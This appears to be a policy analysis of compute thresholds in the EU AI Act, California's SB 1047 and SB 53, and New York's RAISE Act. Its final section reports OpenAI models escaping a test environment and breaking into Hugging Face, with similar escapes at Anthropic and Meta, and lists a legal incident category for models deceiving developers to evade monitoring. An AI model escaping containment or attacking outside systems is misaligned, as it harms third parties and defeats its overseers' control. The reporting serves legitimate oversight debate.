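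The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. The words "state of the art" favour a threshold that follows the training compute of the leading models, which has grown. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models and that the Commission could change the value or add further thresholds.

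It had done neither by the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had just revised much of the Act, delaying the rules for high-risk systems and banning certain sexual imagery, but it did not change Articles 51 to 55. It also restated the Commission's power to amend the threshold, which runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. There is no sign of a change since. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to veto a delegated act, so an amendment that reached them after early September could hardly have taken effect by early December.

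That procedure is fast compared with passing a law. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month veto period, or 3.2 if Parliament or the Council extends it to six months. The larger delay comes before the procedure starts, while the Commission decides whether to act.

The European Commission has moved faster on the threshold for general-purpose models, which it controls directly because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines. It raised this threshold to 10^23 operations between a public consultation in April 2025 and publication in July, after concluding that the small research models behind the earlier value were unrepresentative. The guidelines offer no replacement for 10^25. They describe training compute as an imperfect proxy but the most suitable basis "at present" for identifying general-purpose models, and leave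 open a later move to benchmarks.

In their advice to the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the Commission to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. They accepted that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but would do so only as a last resort, because each reduction would bring many older models back under it.

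Their recommendation depends on training compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, while the older estimate for efficiency is 2.8 and the newer estimates are 10 or more. If the newer estimates are right, a developer with less than a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up within about a year, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss more such developers than the current one.

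A threshold of 10^26 would not have stayed selective for long either. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that level. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, more than Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine.

### Capable models below the line

The best-known example of a capable model under the threshold is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula yields

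6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. The hardware figures agree. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit number format. At 35 percent of that speed, they would have needed 53 days, and DeepSeek reported a pre-training period of just under two months. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the model would still fall below the line.

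The result depends heavily on counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and using all of them in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. Counting only active parameters is correct, but it means that a design that saves computation also keeps the model below the threshold.

Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, five months before DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues calculate that training the Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. The presumption therefore covered only the Llama model, even though DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report.

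| Model | Release | Training compute | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.4 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | over 10^26 FLOP | over 10 |
| Magic's base model | 2026 | about 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by further training V3. The figure in the table assumes that this stage took about 20 percent of the total compute, the share that Erben and colleagues report. The Act counts all later training toward the threshold, but a developer that starts far below it, as DeepSeek did with V3, can still stay under it. Magic's model, discussed earlier, is a more recent case, though its reported advantage is in predicting text, which does not guarantee equally good performance on tasks.

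EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If algorithms have since become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with between 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower figure is below even the 10^23 test for a general-purpose model. The Act is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, so missing a model that only matches the leaders of 2023 is not a failure by its own standard, though it would be a serious one for a law meant to control a fixed set of abilities. The Act's threshold fails only when an efficient developer gets close to the current frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP, as DeepSeek did.

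### Ordinary models above the line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The total has almost certainly grown a good deal since then, but nobody has an exact figure because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Forecasts in the study by Erben and colleagues ranged from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

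Epoch AI's search method has become less reliable as algorithms have improved. To find undisclosed large models, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold, such as the original GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2023, such a score was good evidence of a very large training run, but a developer may now reach it with a smaller run by using newer methods.

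Each additional model above the threshold creates work for its provider and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. A company that trains an unremarkable model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify, test and report like the developer of a model trained with ten times as much compute. But it has a good case for an exemption, because the Commission does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when judging a provider's arguments. If officials granted exemptions generously, they could achieve much of what a higher threshold would.

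But the Act describes such exemptions as exceptional, and each requires its own submission and decision. The procedure suits occasional cases, such as a huge model with narrow abilities. If most models just above 10^25 FLOP have become ordinary, raising the threshold would spare providers and the Commission the paperwork.

### Hooker's objection and the first filter

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* centres on examples like these. Hooker, quoted earlier on the uncertain link between compute and risk, led the AI company Cohere's research lab at the time. Hooker observed that small recent models were beating much larger older ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Developers were also improving finished models with methods that need little training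 compute, such as better instructions, search tools and more reasoning during use. Hooker concluded that a fixed threshold would probably miss the risks it was meant to catch, and preferred thresholds that adjust automatically, combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler, whose paper appeared shortly before Hooker's, agree with much of the diagnosis but defend the threshold as a first filter, to be followed by notification and evaluation. They suggest that better algorithms might weaken the link between a given threshold and the level of risk only gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. They also consider compute much more suitable as a first filter than any other proposed measure.

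The AI Act largely follows this sequence. If a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its provider must find out how dangerous it is and deal with the risks, but the crossing doesn't trigger a ban or a requirement to use a particular safeguard. Hooker's objection is therefore much weaker for models above the threshold, because a mistaken presumption leads only to an unnecessary round of testing and reporting.

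The reply is weaker for models below the threshold, because no evaluation follows for them. The suggestion that change might be gradual has also become harder to defend. Heim was one of the four experts who advised the Joint Research Centre in 2025, and Erben and colleagues wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They added that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

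### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

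There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, although Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. The power is fairly new. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it has been able to enforce them with fines only since 2 August 2026.

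The main practical obstacle is that the Commission has to find models below the threshold itself. Their providers have no reason to volunteer for extra duties, whereas providers above the threshold know their own models and have an incentive to argue for an exemption. Documentation can help the Commission, because providers of general-purpose models must record details such as the computational resources they used and give them to the AI Office on request. Models released under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from this requirement, and some of the most efficient models are open, but anyone can download and test an open model.

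Regulators could also adapt Erben and colleagues' suggestion to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The suggestion was meant to detect false reporting, but these investigations would also identify honest developers with very efficient methods, whose models are the natural candidates for designation.

In principle, the Act already covers those developers without any designation, because Article 51(1) includes every model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But a provider can't apply that rule without an agreed way to measure capability, and the Commission has yet to specify one in a delegated act. For now, the guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

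Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a measure that could fill this gap. It combines scores on several benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the programming test HumanEval, into a weighted total, and compares this with the total for a reference model that the regulator chooses. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks as well as amend the compute threshold. The benchmarks would need regular replacement, because leading models now score near the maximum on some of them, but adding them would close the gap more thoroughly than designation. An efficient model would then enter the class because of its capabilities, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

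Designation can work for a few exceptional models a year if the Commission acts quickly. It is a poor substitute for a working threshold if efficient developers regularly reach the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP, because officials would have to find and assess each model after it had become capable, and often after its release. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, designating the model can't recall the copies. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a difficult case even for a willing regulator, because it came out about seven months before the relevant rules applied. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and by then DeepSeek-V3 will be more than two and a half years old and far behind the frontier.

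## California's SB 1047: a compute limit joined to a cost limit

The EU AI Act's threshold counts only operations, but a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 also considered cost. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost limit would have exempted smaller developers, but as computation became cheaper, it would also have exempted larger and larger training runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York passed a similar cost test the following year and then dropped it.

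### What the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a developer could produce one by training a new model or by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on additional data).

| | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | more than 10^26 | more than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | at least 3 × 10^25 | more than $10 million |

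A model had to meet both conditions in its row. The developer calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud compute (computing power rented from data-centre companies) at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", rather than its actual bill. A company that owned its chips therefore couldn't avoid the law by reporting low internal costs, and every developer could work out whether the law would cover a model before training began.

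The bill's duties were heavy, which helps to explain its narrow scope. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

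SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue new figures for both operations limits by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original limits would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could not have changed the dollar limits, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* and the legal blog Inside Global Tech both point out. Those limits would only have risen each year, from 2026, with California's consumer price index.

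An annual deadline is stricter than the EU's rule, under which the Commission decides when an update is necessary. The agency would have had to consider how much computation had gone into covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. This evidence could show that the limit was too low or about right, but it could hardly reveal a dangerous model below the limit. The agency could also have considered other evidence under a more general instruction to reflect technological developments.

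### When a large run becomes cheap

With C for training compute and p(t) for the price of one operation, as before, the test for a new model was

C > L and C × p(t) > K

where L is the operations limit and K is the dollar limit. Dividing the second condition by the price turns the two into one threshold:

C > the larger of L and K/p(t)

The compute limit of 10^26 operations and the cost limit of $100 million coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. At higher prices, every run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the cost limit has no effect. At lower prices, the cost limit sets the threshold, and a run of 10^26 operations costs too little to be covered.

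The compute and cost limits roughly coincided when the legislature was considering the bill. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned says that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. If the run cost $70 million, the $100 million limit would already have raised the threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

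Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and cloud prices followed chip prices, the same training run would cost $67 million in 2025 and $30 million in 2027. Models that were already covered would stay covered, because the bill calculated their cost using prices at the start of training. But a competitor who repeated the run a year later would get an equally capable model without any of the bill's duties. Anyone who then fine-tuned the competitor's model would also be exempt from the fine-tuning rule, which applied only to covered models.

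Falling prices could have taken models out of SB 1047's coverage because the bill required a model to exceed both the compute limit and the cost limit. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however little the training cost.

But cloud prices don't always follow chip prices. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the hourly price of a one-year rental of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to surging demand for Anthropic's models and open models. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 35 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes 79 million chip-hours, which would have cost $135 million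 at the October price and $187 million at the March price.

At either H100 price, the dollar limit would not yet have exempted anyone who trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on H100s in the usual 16-bit format. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists three models that Epoch AI was tracking above that size in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. But a developer who trained in an 8-bit format, which can nearly double a chip's speed, might have cut the cost of the $187 million run to about $93 million, below the dollar limit.

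The bill also did not specify which chips and contracts to include in the average market price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures suggest that two honest developers could have estimated quite different costs for the same training run. They do not give the price of an operation, because the mix of chips on offer changed over the period and a newer chip does far more work in an hour.

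The dollar limit would also have restricted the agency, which could always raise the threshold by raising L but could lower it only to K/p(t), the number of operations that $100 million buys. At $1 for 10^18 operations, that is 10^26, so cutting L would have achieved nothing. At the H100 price of March 2026, it is about 5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have cost around $6 million at that price and stayed exempt whatever the agency decided. The legislature told the agency to cover models that posed a significant risk, but the agency could not have covered any that cost less than $100 million to train.

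The bill's fines also depended on cloud prices. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* capped the penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. At Epoch AI's rate, the cap for a run of a given size would have fallen by about a third each year. For a newly trained model, it could not have fallen below $10 million, because the bill did not cover runs that cost less than $100 million.

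### A threshold set only in dollars

Once computation cost less than $1 for 10^18 operations, SB 1047 would have worked as a cost-indexed threshold, one set in dollars spent on training computation rather than in operations. The number of operations needed to reach such a threshold grows at the same rate as price-performance. If $100 million bought 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, the same amount buys 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent a year, gives 2.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

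Epoch AI's 49 percent figure is adjusted for inflation, so it applies to a cost limit that rises with inflation, as California's did. For a limit that stays fixed in nominal dollars, the figure is 45 percent. Both are averages over an uneven period. Price-performance hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A compute threshold tied to cost would therefore have barely changed at first and then risen sharply.

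Better algorithms increase what developers can do with those extra operations. The table compares a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a cost-indexed one of $100 million, assuming that price-performance grows by 49 percent a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.8 a year, the older estimate from Ho and colleagues. The table gives effective compute in 2024 terms.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | Effective compute at the fixed threshold | Effective compute at the cost-indexed threshold |
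|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | $67 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $45 million | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | $30 million | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^27 |

By 2027, the strongest exempt model has 22 times the effective compute of its 2024 counterpart under the fixed threshold, and 73 times under the cost-indexed one. Better algorithms account for most of the increase in both cases. The strongest exempt model's effective compute grows tenfold in about 2.2 years under the fixed threshold and about 1.6 years under the cost-indexed one.

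The cost-indexed threshold protects small developers. A start-up that can spend $20 million on a run would cross the fixed threshold around 2028, when 10^26 operations would cost that much, even if its budget hadn't grown. It would never cross the cost-indexed threshold on that budget. The cost-indexed threshold also keeps compliance costs small relative to the cost of the run. If the audits and paperwork cost $1 million, they add at most 1 percent to a run that costs $100 million or more, but over 3 percent to one that costs $30 million.

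The cost limit also keeps the number of covered firms steadier as chips get cheaper, but that number still grows if companies spend more, as they have been doing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts annual growth at 3.5 times for frontier training costs and 5 times for training compute. A developer who spent $10 million on a run in 2024 and kept pace with those trends would pass $100 million in about 22 months, compared with 17 months for a fixed threshold of 10^26.

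A threshold based on training cost can't hold capability constant. Under the table's assumptions, an ability that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1.4 million in 2027. To keep covering that ability, legislators would have to cut the dollar limit by a factor of about four every year. SB 1047 instead raised the limit with consumer prices. As with a fixed threshold, this matters less in a law meant to give early notice of new abilities than in one meant to control a particular ability.

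Michigan legislators have proposed a test based on spending alone. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure is aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1. The bill would cover such a model only if its developer also spent heavily on others. Magic's highly efficient base model cost $4 million, so it would have fallen below even the lower limit.

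### The veto and the authors' defence

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

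The point about small models is sound, as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn shows, and cheaper computation strengthens it. Newsom wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention the agency's power to update the operations limits. That power would have been a weak answer to his concern, because the dollar limit kept the agency from extending the bill to models that were cheap to train.

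The argument about settings is less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A rule based on use makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. But a general model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, and anyone who steals its parameters can use it in any setting. Regulators need some way to choose which general models to examine before release, and Newsom did not propose one.

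In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", noting that leading AI researchers had helped to write it, and warned that the veto left developers with only voluntary commitments. He stressed that the bill covered only the most powerful systems, those costing over $100 million to train. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, likewise defended it as a light-touch bill that covered only those who spent at least $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, and operators of very large computing clusters.

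This defence answers the charge that the bill would burden start-ups, but not Newsom's claim that cost is a poor guide to danger, because a developer's budget mainly shows whether it can afford to comply. The operations limit was the part of the definition that tracked capability, and falling prices would gradually have made it irrelevant.

One provision did extend to models below the thresholds. A company with a covered model could not punish employees for telling the authorities about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any of its models. Employees of companies without a covered model had no such protection.

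After the veto, Newsom commissioned advice from a group of academics and policy experts. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues published it in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, they found static thresholds like SB 1047's both too narrow and too broad, and wanted regulators to consider a model's abilities, who has access to it and where people use it.

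The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), called compute thresholds, combined with other measures, the best option for now. But it expected better algorithms, cheaper computation or distillation to make any threshold obsolete, and concluded that ease of updating should be "a core design consideration". SB 1047 made its operations limits easy to update, but not its dollar limits. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no training-cost test.

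### New York's cost test and its replacement

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used SB 1047's two limits, 10^26 operations and $100 million at cloud prices. It counted only the cost of the final training run, which leaves out experiments and failed attempts. It had no inflation adjustment and no procedure for updating the figures, so the number of operations that $100 million buys would have risen at the nominal rate of 45 percent a year.

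The RAISE Act added a test for distilled models. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. The Act set no compute threshold for these models, so the limit was based on cost alone. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

The test would have applied to fewer developers than it seems to, because the act's duties covered only a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled one would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have stopped companies that were already covered from releasing small, capable models outside the rules.

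CSIS suggests that concern about DeepSeek prompted the clause and that legislators dropped it after seeing its weakness. Distillation is one of several ways to make a small model capable, and the clause would not have covered an equally dangerous model built another way.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with the cost tests still in it, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model only by computing operations. The threshold is still 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The most extensive duties now apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

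Cheaper computation can no longer exempt a training run from the New York law. It can bring smaller companies under the law, but those below the revenue limit have lighter duties, chiefly to publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins in January 2027. From 2028, the state office that administers the law must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

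## California's SB 53 and the proposals to lower its threshold

Senate Bill 53, Senator Wiener's narrower bill of 2025, dropped the earlier test based on the cost of a training run. It combines a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of the developer's revenue. Governor Newsom signed it that September. Its official name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and most of the duties it imposes are to disclose information. By December 2026, a co-founder of Anthropic had revealed that most of the models the company released that year fell below the threshold, and a California legislator had introduced a bill to lower it to 10^25.

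### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The 10^26 figure predates the law, and CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

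A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains such a model or starts a training run that it intends to be that large. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final text, the definition is based on the computation that the developer itself uses or intends to use. A start-up therefore does not seem to become a frontier developer by adapting someone else's very large model.

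Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

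Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set a standard for the framework to meet.

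As under New York's amended law, the revenue test applies to the company rather than the training run, so falling prices can't exempt a run. At the prices discussed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $190 million to $400 million. Few companies without large revenues can pay for one, apart from laboratories funded by investors. Smaller companies that cross 10^26 as prices fall will have only the lighter duties, so the revenue test deals fairly well with a threshold that has become too low for them. It doesn't address capable models that need fewer than 10^26 operations.

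Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. The final law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving those excluded models.

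Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that the law's two abrupt limits could lead companies to stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The compute limit is easier to avoid, since a developer with efficient training methods gives up little by stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, although CSIS gives its deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports flexible duties, but it is harder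 to apply to SB 53's compute threshold, which is the least flexible part of the law.

### A yearly review that can only recommend

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must assess recent developments and advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. The bill's July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly assessment.

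The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the review as the law's way of dealing with better algorithms. It warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models below 10^26 FLOP, and cited DeepSeek's latest models as an example the threshold already missed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested these models and found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

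Yearly reports are frequent enough to reveal such a problem, but legislation based on them would take effect too late to correct it. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January, legislators might pass a bill by September that takes effect the following January. During that year, developers' methods would again become 3 to 10 times as efficient, at the rates that seemed most defensible for new abilities. Even if legislators promptly followed every recommendation, each new threshold would be about a year out of date when it took effect.

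### Frontier models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models took far less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as more computation. AI companies usually keep these figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but he thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about.

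Some of the models under 10^26 advanced the frontier. That matters more than how many were under it, because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Using a fixed threshold as an early warning assumes that new abilities appear first in training runs above it. At 10^26, this assumption has failed for at least one leading developer. It looked safer in October 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment expected other major companies to soon join OpenAI and xAI above the threshold.

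The disclosure also supports the view that algorithms have improved quickly in very large training runs, which experiments on small models can't show. xAI's February 2025 model, Grok-3, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have outperformed Grok-3, and some Claude models did so with less computation. The models come from different companies as well as different dates, so comparing them doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement.

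Even if most of Anthropic's models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a single run above that threshold would make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires reports on new models and incidents only for frontier models. If a Claude model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Anthropic could release it without the report required for a possibly weaker model trained above the threshold.

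McCandlish did not give a total for any model or explain the method of counting. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. If a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 in these later stages, its legal total would be 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but a count of pre-training alone would put it below. If a larger model helped train a smaller one, a developer might or might not include the larger model's operations in the smaller model's total. McCandlish's statement is good evidence that a leading company can work near or below 10^26, but it does not give enough detail to calculate how far below the threshold the frontier now lies.

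### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for a gap in the law that an incident in July 2026 had made obvious. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

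One possible explanation is that the models had used too little computation to count as frontier models. The other is that the break-in was not one of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 makes reportable.

| Reportable incident involving a frontier model | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
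| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from the kind of event the law calls catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | A materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour |

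An autonomous cyberattack can count as catastrophic, but only at the scale in the second row. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can therefore be reportable only as deception. Whether this incident qualified would depend on how the models got out, whether OpenAI's tests were meant to provoke an escape, and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk, and reasonable officials could disagree. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year had to be reported.

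Among their concessions to opponents in 2025, legislators made a late change that limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. Without it, the state would have had a stronger basis for demanding a report.

The evidence that compute decided the matter is weaker. It rests on a statement by McCandlish, who also said that Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, so McCandlish may have been speaking partly from knowledge of Anthropic's own models. OpenAI could settle the question for the two models that attacked Hugging Face by publishing their training compute. If they were below 10^26 operations, the company had no duty to report them, however much harm they did.

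In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Both changes concern the type of conduct or the stage of development rather than the size of the model, which suggests that compute was not the main obstacle.

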